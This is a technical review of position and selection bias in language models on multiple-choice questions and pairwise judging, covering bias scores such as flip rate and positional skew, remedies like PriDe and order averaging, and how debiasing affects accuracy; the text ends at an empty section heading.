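# Training language models to ignore answer order: methods against position and selection bias, and their effect on accuracy

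## What selection bias is, and why one would train it away

Selection bias is a language model's tendency to choose an option because of its letter or its place in a list, rather than its content. The order of the options carries no information about which one is right. The bias can affect test results, since many tests of what a model knows are multiple-choice, and it can affect comparisons in which developers ask a model to pick the better of two responses.

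In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were A heat, B light, C solar and D electrical, and the model correctly answered A. They then rotated the options so that "heat" was at B, then C, then D. The model answered A every time, although A was now electrical, then solar, then light. In these three versions, it still gave "heat" 44%, 44% and 32% of the total probability for the four letters, and gave nearly all the rest to A.

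Each arrangement of the same options is an ordering. K options have K! orderings: 24 for four options, 120 for five.

### Letter or place

Either of two preferences could produce the radiator result. Label bias is a preference for an option's symbol, such as "A". Position bias is a preference for an option's place in the prompt, such as first. The two look the same in an ordinary prompt, because the first option is always labeled "A".

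Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate label bias from position bias in 20 models. One was gpt-3.5-turbo, which then ran ChatGPT. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, its accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. When they shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, the standard deviation barely changed (5.1). When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0. They concluded that label bias, which they call token bias, was the main source of selection bias.

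Position bias was less consistent. Without option letters, LLaMA-13B showed almost no position bias, while LLaMA-30B still showed a pronounced one. Removing the letters also usually lowered accuracy, so it was useful as an experiment but not as a fix.

A year later, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) got nearly the opposite result in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. They counted how often a model changed its answer when they reversed the letters but left the options in place, and how often it did when they reversed the options and kept each one's letter attached. Across PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 on six benchmarks, reversing the options changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 cases. On MMLU, Gemini Pro changed 32% of its answers when the options were reversed and 19% when only the letters were. Llama 2 showed no consistent pattern.

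These findings conflict less than they seem to. Zheng and colleagues used a standard deviation that measures a consistent preference in the pooled answers, whereas Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, including changes that cancel out when pooled. A model whose choices shift with the order but in no consistent direction would score low on the first measure and high on the second. Both biases exist, and their mixture varies by model.

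The direction of the bias also varies between models. On MMLU questions with the right answers spread evenly over the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while gpt-3.5-turbo favoured C. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), which covers five languages, reports that Qwen models favour late positions, contrary to the common belief that language models favour early ones.

### What it does to benchmarks and judges

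The damage to benchmarks is clearest in the answer-moving test, which puts every correct answer at the same letter and measures how much accuracy changes. Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A, and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. With the answers at A, it beat gpt-3.5-turbo, which scored 65.3% in that test but was 14 points ahead in the original order. Those models date from 2023, but in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) still found that reversing the options changed GPT-6.1-sol's choice on 170 of 1,700 questions, with almost no change in its overall accuracy.

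A judge model is a language model used to decide which of two responses is better. Early studies found that GPT-4, as a judge, favoured the response from "Assistant 1". Zheng and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew whether the number or the position caused this, so any repair must address both possibilities.

Bias matters more in automatic verdicts than on an exam, because developers use the verdicts to train other models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models, whose scores guide this kind of training, and reports position bias in every one tested. Most favoured the first option over the last, but one built on the older DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last. A model trained on such scores can learn the same preference.

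### Reading off an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The way to get a multiple-choice answer that takes the least computation is to stop at the first step, compare the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D", and pick the most probable. The radiator answers came from this method. Alternatively, one can let the model write its reply and then extract the choice from the text.

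Taking a model's most probable first letter as its answer can give very different results from reading the answer it writes. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on four small chat models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families. In Gemma-7B, they disagreed on 57% of questions, and accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% by first letter and 50.8% by written answer. The written answers also changed less when the options were reordered, except in Mistral-7B, where the two methods nearly always agreed. Some of the selection bias in older studies therefore comes from how the researchers read the answer, and a comparison between two remedies means little unless answers are read the same way for both.

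Selection bias remained even when the answer was read from the model's text. Zheng and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo, which returned only text, to reason step by step before answering, and the spread across letters on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 points. Explicitly instructing the model to treat the shuffled options fairly raised the spread to 6.1.

### Where order enters the computation

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process a prompt in layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's internal representation with a weighted mixture of other tokens' representations. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the transformer's components and found that only two treat a token differently depending on its position.

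Causal attention and positional encoding can both make a language model sensitive to the order of answer options. With causal attention, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the model computes its representation of option D with options A to C available, but computes option A's with none of the others. Positional encoding gives the model information about where tokens are in the text. In the most common form, rotary encoding, the model rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position, so that the attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

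Causal attention and rotary position encoding favour different positions. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer made only of attention layers, causal attention brings the first token's share of every other token's context towards 100% as layers are added. Early tokens influence later ones both directly and through the tokens in between, and each layer compounds the effect. Rotary encoding weakens attention over distance and so favours nearby text, which is the end of the list when the model is about to answer. Which effect is stronger depends on the network, and this fits the finding that different models favour different positions.

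Neither mechanism explains label bias, because neither depends on whether the symbol is "A" or "C". Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern of bias within a family of models trained on the same data, so training data alone does not seem to explain it either. They could only speculate that label bias comes from an interaction of data, model size and training settings.

### Remedies that need no training

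Several remedies work on a finished model, and any training method has to justify itself against them.

**Order averaging** means asking the model the same question with the options in several orders and averaging each option's probability across them, whatever its letter. For a question with K options, using all K! orderings guarantees that the result doesn't depend on order, but this takes 24 queries for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. The usual compromise is to use only the K rotations, which put each option at each letter once. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) saved up to 54% of the tokens by processing the question text once and reusing the result, though every ordering still needs its own pass over the options.

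**PriDe**, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed, estimates how much the model favours each letter regardless of content and divides that preference out. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is a product of two parts:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option shown at that letter})$$

PriDe estimates the model's prior for each answer letter by averaging that letter's log probability over the K rotations of a question's options. Each letter holds every option exactly once across the rotations, so the options' content adds the same constant to every letter's average, and the remaining differences come from the prior. PriDe does this for a small sample of questions, say 5%, averages the resulting priors, and divides every other question's letter probabilities by that average. It doesn't need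 the correct answers. With four options and a 5% sample, it uses an average of 1.15 queries per question.

In a worked example from *SATA-BENCH* (2025), the prior over options A to D is 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on a new question. Dividing these probabilities by the prior gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the answer changes from A to B.

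The reversal product, from Wei and colleagues, asks the question twice, once with the options in the given order and once in reverse. It multiplies the two probabilities that each option received and picks the option with the largest product. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points on the six benchmarks. Because reversal exchanges A with D and B with C, it exactly cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but it does not correct a preference for the two outer letters over the two inner ones.

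Ok and colleagues compared PriDe and the reversal product on 41 open-weight models. On questions with at least three options, the accuracy gap between the best and worst letter in the answer-moving test averaged 16.7 points. PriDe cut the gap to 9.6 points, and the reversal product cut it to 8.2. The reversal product also reduced the number of questions whose answer changed with the order by about a third, while PriDe barely reduced it.

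The radiator question suggests why one average correction cannot fit every question. Suppose PriDe had estimated that Phi-3-mini favours A one and a half times as much as any other letter. Dividing by that prior would restore "heat" in the two rotations where A led by 56 to 44, but "light" would still win in the third, where A led by 68 to 32. The answers would lean less towards A but would still change with the order of the options.

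**Bias Node Pruning** edits the model itself, but without training. In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options of 32 questions and compared the model's internal representations in the orderings it got wrong with those in the orderings it got right. Within a question only the order differs, so the average difference gives a direction associated with the bias. The model's final weight matrix turns the last representation into scores for tokens. They set to zero the rows of this matrix that interact most strongly with the bias direction, which meant 32 rows in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and 128 in Bloomz-7B.

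On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, pruning raised accuracy from 52.3% to 56.7% in Llama-3 and from 43.9% to 46.8% in Bloomz. In Mistral, which had the least bias to begin with, accuracy fell slightly, from 67.4% to 67.2%. Adding an "I don't know" option to the prompt raised Llama-3's accuracy more, to 60.7%, so the benefit of pruning seems modest.

### The case for training

Order averaging multiplies the computation needed for every query, and the reversal product doubles it. A model that reasons at length before answering must generate another long text for each additional ordering. PriDe adds very little computation but leaves most order-dependent answers in place. It also needs the letter probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide; for gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues had to approximate them by sampling 100 answers.

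Training-level debiasing changes the model's weights through further training, so that one ordinary query gives an answer that depends less on order. The extra computation is needed only once, during training, so Guda and colleagues recommend this approach for large deployments and wherever response time matters. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, arguing that training can repair the faulty reasoning behind the bias, whereas corrections at the time of use adjust surface probabilities.

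Whether training away selection bias improves accuracy has to be tested, because a model can become consistent by giving the same wrong answer in every ordering. Guda and colleagues noticed that a model can also become perfectly insensitive to order by assigning every option the same probability. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, since retraining requires access to the weights.

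The training methods combine a few standard techniques. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on prompts paired with the desired answers, which makes those answers more probable. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the resources this requires by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to selected weight matrices, written as the product of two thin matrices. It can train as few as 8,192 numbers to correct a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which contains nearly 17 million.

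Other methods need a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

which is zero only when the two agree on every option. Distillation uses such a measure to train a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher", and the teacher can be the same model after order averaging. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A KL penalty commonly keeps the model close to its starting point while this goes on.

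## How order dependence is measured

Researchers use at least six scores for order dependence. Some measure how often a model changes its answer when the options are reordered, and others measure how strongly it favors certain letters. Training can improve one kind of score and leave the other unchanged, so a claim that a method "halved selection bias" is hard to interpret without knowing which score fell. In the formulas below, N is the number of questions and K is the number of options per question.

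### Scores that need the correct answers

The answer-moving test gives one accuracy for each letter. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, reduce these to a single number, the mean absolute change from the accuracy in the original order:

$$\mu_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\text{Acc}_i - \text{Acc}_0\right|$$

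Here Acc₀ is the original accuracy and Accᵢ is the accuracy with every correct answer at letter i. After ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU, LLaMA2-7B scored 54.6% in the original order, and 65.7%, 45.6%, 58.4% and 47.8% with the correct answers at A, B, C and D. These scores differ from the original by 11.1, 9.0, 3.8 and 6.8 points, an average of 7.7.

RStd, which Zheng and colleagues introduced with PriDe, needs only one pass through the benchmark. The recall of a letter is the share of questions with their correct answer at that letter that the model gets right. RStd is the standard deviation of these recalls:

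$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

Recalls are not skewed by how many correct answers each letter has, whereas simply counting how often the model picks each letter would make a perfect model look biased towards C on a benchmark with many correct answers at C. However, each letter's recall comes from a different set of questions, so if the hard questions happen to have their answers at D, RStd rises without any bias. Zheng and colleagues therefore assume that the correct answers are randomly placed, and they found that shuffling the options made no obvious difference to the measured bias.

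Balanced RStd doesn't need that assumption. It uses every question K times, with the correct option placed once at each of the K letters, and takes the standard deviation of the K accuracies. For LLaMA-30B on MMLU, this is about 9.7 percentage points.

CKLD (choice Kullback–Leibler divergence), from Choi and colleagues, compares two sets of letter frequencies:

$$\text{CKLD} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

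where pᵢ is the share of correct answers at letter i and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers at that letter. It also uses one ordering. On ARC-Challenge, the letter counts that Wei and colleagues published for GPT-3.5 give a CKLD of about 0.01, while Choi and colleagues measured 0.49 for Llama-3-8B. A CKLD of zero only means that the totals match, and a model could reach it while answering the wrong questions with each letter. At the other extreme, the formula has no finite value if the model never picks some letter. This does happen: LLaMA2-7B never chose D on ARC-Challenge.

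The same change can also move these scores in opposite directions. When Choi and colleagues gave Bloomz an "I don't know" option on ARC-Challenge, its CKLD fell from 0.283 to 0.147, but its relative standard deviation (the spread of performance across letters divided by the mean) rose from 0.461 to 0.590.

### Scores that need only the model's choices

The fluctuation rate of Wei and colleagues is the share of questions on which the model picks different content in the given order and in the reverse order:

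$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{q : \text{choice}_{\text{forward}}(q) \neq \text{choice}_{\text{reverse}}(q)\}$$

Comparing a model's answers under two orderings of the options requires no answer key. It can miss much of the order dependence, because a model may choose the same answer when the options are ordered ABCD and DCBA but a different one when they are ordered BCDA.

Plurality agreement uses all K! orderings. It comes from Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. For each question, one finds the option that the model chose most often and takes the share of orderings in which it chose that option:

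$$\text{PPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\frac{\max_k n_{q,k}}{K!}$$

where n is the number of orderings of question q in which the model chose option k. With four options the lowest possible value is 25%. A model that always answers A gets exactly this, since each option stands at A in a quarter of the orderings. Random guessing scores somewhat higher, because some option always comes out ahead by chance. Robinson and colleagues point out that a model that does badly on a task but answers consistently still scores high.

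Recent training studies report plurality agreement under other names. In their 2026 reinforcement-learning paper, Zheng and colleagues call it "consistency" for multiple-choice questions, but for judge models they use the same word for the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. The judge measure can fall to zero, while the multiple-choice measure cannot fall below 25%, so a consistency of 40% means different things for the two tasks.

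Their consistent accuracy has a similar problem. It is strict for pairs, where the model must be right in both orders, but for multiple choice it only requires the model's most frequent choice over 24 orderings to be right, which amounts to scoring a majority vote. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B had a consistent accuracy of 78.9% on ARC-Challenge, but its average accuracy, which is what a user who asks once can expect, was 73.0%.

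### Scores that use probabilities

A model's confidence can shift with the order even when its answer doesn't. The Permutation Bias Metric of Guda and colleagues captures this by taking the variance of each option's probability across all K! orderings and averaging over the options:

$$\text{PBM}(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Var}_{\pi}\big[P(o_k \mid q, \pi)\big]$$

Suppose a judge model compares responses X and Y, and gives X a probability of 0.9 when X comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. X wins both times, so the fluctuation rate is zero. But the probabilities of X and Y each have a variance of 0.0225 across the two orders, so the variance-based metric is 0.0225. Unlike the fluctuation rate, this metric can also serve as a training loss, because probabilities vary smoothly with the model's weights.

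*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) defines separate scores for two kinds of order dependence. Permutation sensitivity is the average divergence between the option probabilities in two orderings of the same question. Positional bias is how far the letters' probabilities, averaged over all orderings, diverge from an even split. A model with no permutation sensitivity has no positional bias, but a model can be sensitive to order without favouring any letter overall.

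| Score | Correct answers needed? | Orderings per question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in the answer-moving test | Yes | K, plus the original |
| RStd | Yes | 1 |
| Balanced RStd | Yes | K |
| CKLD | Yes | 1 |
| Fluctuation rate | No | 2 |
| Plurality agreement | No | K! |
| Permutation Bias Metric | No, but needs probabilities | K! |
| Flip rate and positional skew | No | K rotations, or another balanced set |

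### Splitting a bias score into two factors

The last row of the table comes from Ok and colleagues, who showed in October 2026 that one common type of bias score is exactly the product of two simpler quantities. Their result applies to balanced sets of orderings, in which every option appears equally often at every letter. The K rotations are the smallest such set for a full list of letters.

Let f(r) be the share of all the model's answers, over all questions and orderings, that fall on letter r. A model that ignored order would put 1/K of its answers on each letter. The pooled SD measures the departure from that:

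$$\text{pooled SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r}\left(f(r)-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2}$$

Now divide the questions into stable ones, where the model chooses the same content in every ordering, and flipping ones, where it doesn't. The flip rate FL is the share of flipping questions. On a stable question, the chosen option visits each letter once as the options rotate, so the model's answers land once on every letter. Stable questions therefore contribute an even 1/K to each letter, whether the stable answer is right or wrong. If g(r) is the share of answers on letter r among the flipping questions alone, then

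$$f(r) = (1-\text{FL})\cdot\frac{1}{K} + \text{FL}\cdot g(r)$$

Subtracting 1/K from both sides leaves

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = \text{FL}\cdot\left(g(r)-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Every deviation in the pooled shares is FL times the corresponding deviation among the flipping questions, so the standard deviations are in the same proportion:

$$\text{pooled SD} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

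The positional skew is the standard deviation of g. With four options, it ranges from 0, when the changing answers are spread evenly across the letters, to 0.43, when they all fall on one letter.

Take two models on a four-option benchmark. The first flips on 60% of questions, and its changing answers fall 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% on the four letters, a skew of 0.05. The second flips on only 10% of questions, but 77% of its changing answers fall on A, a skew of 0.30. The products are

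$$0.60\times 0.05 = 0.03 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10\times 0.30 = 0.03$$

The two models are equally biased by pooled SD, but order affects the first model's answer on 600 of 1,000 questions and the second's on 100. They also need different fixes, because the second has a strong preference for A that one could try to remove, while the first has little overall preference.

Ok and colleagues found nearly this situation in real models. The pooled SD was almost the same for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA (a two-option test of physical common sense) and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA (a test of logical reasoning), but it came from opposite combinations of the two factors.

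Balanced RStd has the same ambiguity. When the correct option is at letter j, a model correctly answers all the questions it gets right in every ordering, plus some share h(j) of the flipping questions. The first group is the same for every letter and doesn't affect the standard deviation, so balanced RStd equals the flip rate times the standard deviation of h. Similarly, the gap between the best and worst letter in the answer-moving test equals the flip rate times the range of h. RStd from a single ordering doesn't factor this way.

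The identity fails when the orderings are unbalanced, because a stable question can then skew the totals. The given order and its reverse are unbalanced whenever there are more than two options. Ok and colleagues also tried random sets of four orderings, and in the median case the pooled SD was off by about a sixth. One can correct for the imbalance without an answer key, but using rotations is easier.

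### Accuracy limits how many questions can flip

The flip rate is not independent of accuracy. Over K rotations a model gives N × K answers, and if A is its average accuracy, N × K × (1 − A) of them are wrong. Only one option is correct, so a question whose answer changes must produce at least one wrong answer. The number of flipping questions therefore can't exceed the number of wrong answers, and dividing by N gives

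$$\text{flip rate} \le \min\big(1,\; K(1-\text{accuracy})\big)$$

With four options, a model that is 95% accurate can flip on at most 20% of questions, and one that is 90% accurate can flip on at most 40%. At 75% accuracy or below, a model could flip on every question. With two options, a model that is 90% accurate can flip on at most 20%.

High accuracy caps the flip rate, which matters for training studies because training often raises accuracy. If fine-tuning on science questions lifts a model's accuracy from 80% to 95%, its flip rate must end at or below 20% even if the training did nothing specific about order. The right comparison is therefore with a model that reached similar accuracy through ordinary training. A low flip rate, however, doesn't imply high accuracy.

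The cap also depends on the number of orderings. For all 24 orderings of four options, the same counting argument gives a cap of 24(1 − accuracy), which falls below 100% only when accuracy exceeds about 96%.

### What the flip rate and the skew track

Ok and colleagues measured both factors in their 41 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters. Across combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the flip rate but only −0.33 with the skew.

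The cap might produce some of the −0.95 correlation, but the correlation was still −0.88 among four-option results with accuracy of 75% or less, where the cap has no effect. Wei and colleagues had seen the same tendency with the fluctuation rate: GPT-3.5 changed 18% of its answers on ARC-Challenge, where it was 78% accurate, and 62% on MathQA, where it was 13% accurate.

Flips are concentrated on questions where the model is uncertain. For a flipping question and a stable one picked at random from the same model and benchmark, the flipping one has the smaller gap between its two most probable options, typically 85% of the time. This holds more weakly among questions the model gets wrong in every ordering, so a small gap isn't just a proxy for low accuracy. It is not known whether the uncertainty causes the flips.

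The skew follows the letter prior that PriDe estimates, in both size and direction. Models with a more uneven prior had a larger skew, with a rank correlation of 0.50 after allowing for accuracy. On four-option benchmarks, the cosine similarity was 0.87 (1 would be perfect alignment) between the letters that the prior favoured and the letters models chose on questions where their answers changed. Shuffling the prior's letters reduced the similarity to −0.10.

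The flip rate mostly reflects a model's confidence in its answers, and the skew reflects which letter it chooses most when that confidence is low. Training that teaches a model more about a subject should therefore reduce the flip rate, while training that only evens out its letter preferences should reduce the skew.

The pooled SD and the flip rate can move in opposite directions. This happened in 30% of the comparisons Ok and colleagues made between base models and their post-trained releases, which the developers had trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations. Counting only cases where both changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, the figure was still 16%. Typically, the released model flipped less often, but its remaining flips leaned more heavily towards particular letters. A researcher who looked only at the pooled SD would have concluded that this training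 made order dependence worse.

### PriDe and the reversal product compared

In the same study, Ok and colleagues applied PriDe and the reversal product to the same questions. Both cut balanced RStd from 0.064 to 0.036, so that score alone does not reveal the difference between the two remedies.

The flip rate fell much more under the reversal product than under PriDe. Under PriDe, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping, but another 2.7% started. Under the reversal product, 15.9% stopped and 0.9% started. PriDe did reduce the lean towards the letter that the prior favoured most. Before either remedy, 34.9% of the flipping questions' answers fell on that letter. PriDe reduced this share to 22.8%, and the reversal product reduced it to 26.4%.

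PriDe does not link a model's answers across orderings, whereas the reversal product uses two orderings for each choice. This difference affects leaderboard rankings. For 15.4% of model pairs, which model was more accurate depended on the rotation used. PriDe left that figure unchanged, while the reversal product lowered it to 10.6%. However, part of the reversal product's gain in stability came from questions on which models settled on a wrong answer.

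In earlier work, Liusie and colleagues rescaled a model's letter probabilities so that, on average, no letter had an advantage. For Llama-2-chat-7B on RACE++, a set of English comprehension questions, permutation sensitivity fell only from 0.67 to 0.58. The correction could reduce sensitivity more in pairwise comparisons. When Llama-2-chat-13B judged which of two summaries was more fluent, sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.25.

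Training methods can also improve one score much more than another. The best method of Xue and colleagues cut LLaMA2-7B's mean change in the answer-moving test on MMLU by almost two thirds, from 7.7 to 2.7 points. Plurality agreement rose only from 78.9% to 80.8%, so by this measure the model changed its answers almost as much as before. Guda and colleagues' results also depend on the score. Ok and colleagues note that the fine-tuning in that study lowered the Permutation Bias Metric on average but not CKLD, while PriDe lowered RStd and raised the other two.

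### What a training study should report

Ok and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate, the positional skew and accuracy together. This seems right for training studies, and it takes little extra work, since all three come from the same K rotations. Accuracy should be the average over those rotations, because that is what a user who asks once can expect. The share of questions answered correctly in every ordering would also be useful. It is stricter than a majority vote, and a model can't raise it by giving the same wrong answer every time. RStd and the answer-moving test are still worth including for comparison with older work, preferably in balanced form.

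A pair of responses can be shown to a judge model in only two orders, so the flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the order is swapped. The skew shows whether those verdicts favour the response shown first or the one shown second.

The measured flip rate depends on which orderings are tested. For models tested on four-option questions, the average flip rate was 37.7% across the four rotations and 47.2% across all 24 orderings. The models ranked almost the same either way, so rotations are good enough for comparing them. But about one in ten questions that were stable under rotation flipped under another balanced set of four orderings. A study that trains on rotations and tests only on rotations could therefore overstate how well its improvement generalizes.

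Commercial models can give different replies to an identical prompt, so some answers change for reasons unrelated to order. When Ok and colleagues put the same MMLU questions to gpt-6-luna twice in the same order, 16.8% of its answers changed, compared with 21.0% when they rotated the options. For gpt-6.1-sol the figures were 1.7% and 1.6%, so reordering made no visible difference beyond the noise. Song and colleagues also included this control, repeating the original order eight times to match their eight reordered presentations. Any study that samples its answers needs the same baseline, because training that only makes a model's output less random will also lower its measured flip rate.

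## When removing order dependence raises or lowers accuracy

There is a mathematical reason to expect that removing order dependence won't make a model worse when we measure its errors by the probabilities it assigns. The argument is weaker for accuracy, and it fails when the order carries information about the answer.

### Averaging can't raise the expected loss

Training usually minimises the log loss, which is −log p when a model gives the right answer a probability of p. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. It is a convex function, meaning that its curve bends upwards, and the value of a convex function at an average is never more than the average of its values. If p₁ to p_M are the probabilities that the right answer receives in M orderings, then

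$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \left(-\log p_m\right)$$

The left side is the loss after averaging the model's probabilities over orderings, and the right side is the expected loss from asking once in a random ordering. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 in one ordering and 0.2 in each of three others. The four losses average 1.33, while the averaged probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.20.

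In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019), Chen, Dobriban and Lee prove that averaging a model's predictions over a group of transformations does not raise its expected loss, provided the loss is convex and the transformations leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Reordering the options meets the second condition if the right answer is equally likely to be at any letter. The guarantee is relative to a random ordering, so averaging can still do worse than a benchmark's original order if that order suits the model's letter preference.

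The reversal product, which multiplies two probabilities instead of averaging them, has a similar guarantee. The square root of the right answer's product has a log loss exactly halfway between the two original losses. These square roots add up to at most 1 over all the options, so rescaling them to add up to 1 can't lower the right answer's probability or raise the loss.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove that averaging reduces squared error by exactly the average squared size of the part of the model's output that averaging removes. For a multiple-choice question, this reduction is K times the Permutation Bias Metric.

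The judge model in the previous section, which gave response X a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other, scored 0.0225 on that metric. Averaging over the two orders therefore reduces its squared error by twice that amount, 0.045. If X is the better response, the error falls from 0.17 to 0.125, and if Y is better, it falls from 1.17 to 1.125. The judge picks X both before and after averaging, so its loss falls but its accuracy stays the same.

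The gain shrinks as a model learns from its training data that order doesn't matter. Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the gain for linear regression, where a model learns one weight for each input. Suppose the true output depends only on the sum of 11 inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1. The weights should then all be equal, and learning 11 separate weights instead of one shared weight adds 10/(n − 12) to the model's expected squared error, where n is the number of training examples (more than 12). Averaging over all orders of the inputs removes this extra error, which is 0.5 with 32 examples but only 0.01 with 1,012.

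These guarantees cover averaging a model's outputs but not merely training it on shuffled data. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Its predictions became stable under rotation for new digits, but less stable for pictures of clothing as training went on.

In another experiment, networks trained to do well after averaging their predictions over randomly chosen rotations gave better averaged predictions but worse individual ones. A method meant to fix the answer to one ordinary query should therefore train on the individual orderings, not only on their average.

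### A vote can go either way

Accuracy depends only on which option ranks highest, and it isn't a convex function of the probabilities. Suppose a model answers a question under four orderings of the options, and its most frequent answer is used. This raises expected accuracy on that question from 75% to 100% if the model was right three times, but lowers it from 25% to zero if the model was right once and gave the same wrong answer the other three times.

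Averaging probabilities can have the same effect. In the example above, the right answer received 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 across the four orderings. If one wrong option received all the remaining probability each time, the model was right in one ordering out of four. After averaging, the wrong option wins by 0.7 to 0.3, so accuracy on this question falls from 25% to zero even though the log loss improves.

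The effect on a benchmark score depends on the mix of questions. Suppose answer order affects 200 of 1,000 questions. The model gets 120 of these right in three quarters of the orders. It gets the other 80 right in only one quarter, and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. Asking each of the 200 questions once, in a random order, gives 110 right answers on average, while voting across orders gives 120. If 80 questions are usually right and 120 usually wrong, in the same proportions, asking once gives 90 on average and voting gives 80.

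One reason to expect the favourable mixture is that a preference for a letter spreads wrong answers over different options as the order changes, while knowledge consistently favours the same option. In the radiator question from the first section, Phi-3-mini always answered A, so a vote across the orders ends in a four-way tie. Averaging the probabilities picks "heat", which kept a sizeable share even when it wasn't at A, while each of the other options did well only at A. However, a misconception also favours the same option in every order, so averaging makes the model give that wrong answer more consistently.

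### Accuracy gains from order averaging

Order averaging nearly always raises accuracy. Liusie and colleagues tested it on two FlanT5 models and two Llama 2 chat models (3 to 13 billion parameters), using three multiple-choice benchmarks and four summary-comparison tasks. Accuracy rose in all 28 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was on CosmosQA, a reading test that requires common sense, where Llama2-7B went from 62.1% to 72.0%.

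The gains were much smaller where the model already depended little on order. FlanT5-3B rose only from 86.7% to 87.3% on RACE++. Its developers had already trained it on many tasks, including multiple-choice exams, which probably taught it to pay less attention to order. The larger FlanT5-11B gained 0.1 points on RACE++ but 9.2 points (from 70.5% to 79.7%) when judging which of two summaries was more consistent with its source. Its permutation sensitivity was 0.10 on RACE++ and 0.38 on the summary task.

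Liusie and colleagues also tested how much of the gain comes from removing letter preferences. On CosmosQA, applying the same correction to Llama2-7B's letter probabilities for every question raised accuracy by 1.9 points. Estimating a separate correction for each question, which requires all 24 orderings, raised it by 5.5 points, and full averaging raised it by 9.9. The model's letter preference therefore seems to vary between questions, and correcting it for each question achieves only part of the gain from averaging.

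Guda and colleagues averaged over answer orderings in 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose in 11. The gains were largest on QASC, a science test with eight options. Llama3.2-3B rose from 48.9% to 83.7%, and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, rose from 63.0% to 93.3%. Part of the reason may be that wrong answers can spread across more options.

The exception was Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy fell from 55.2% to 45.5%. Guda and colleagues don't explain the drop. A lucky original order is unlikely to account for all of it, because Phi-2's accuracy on this benchmark varied across orderings with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. The model may have had consistent misconceptions on many of these questions, but an error is also possible, since the study lists Phi-2's starting accuracy on another benchmark as 35.9% in one place and 34.1% in another.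 I would not conclude much from this one result, but it shows why accuracy needs checking.

### Pairs: accuracy and consistent accuracy

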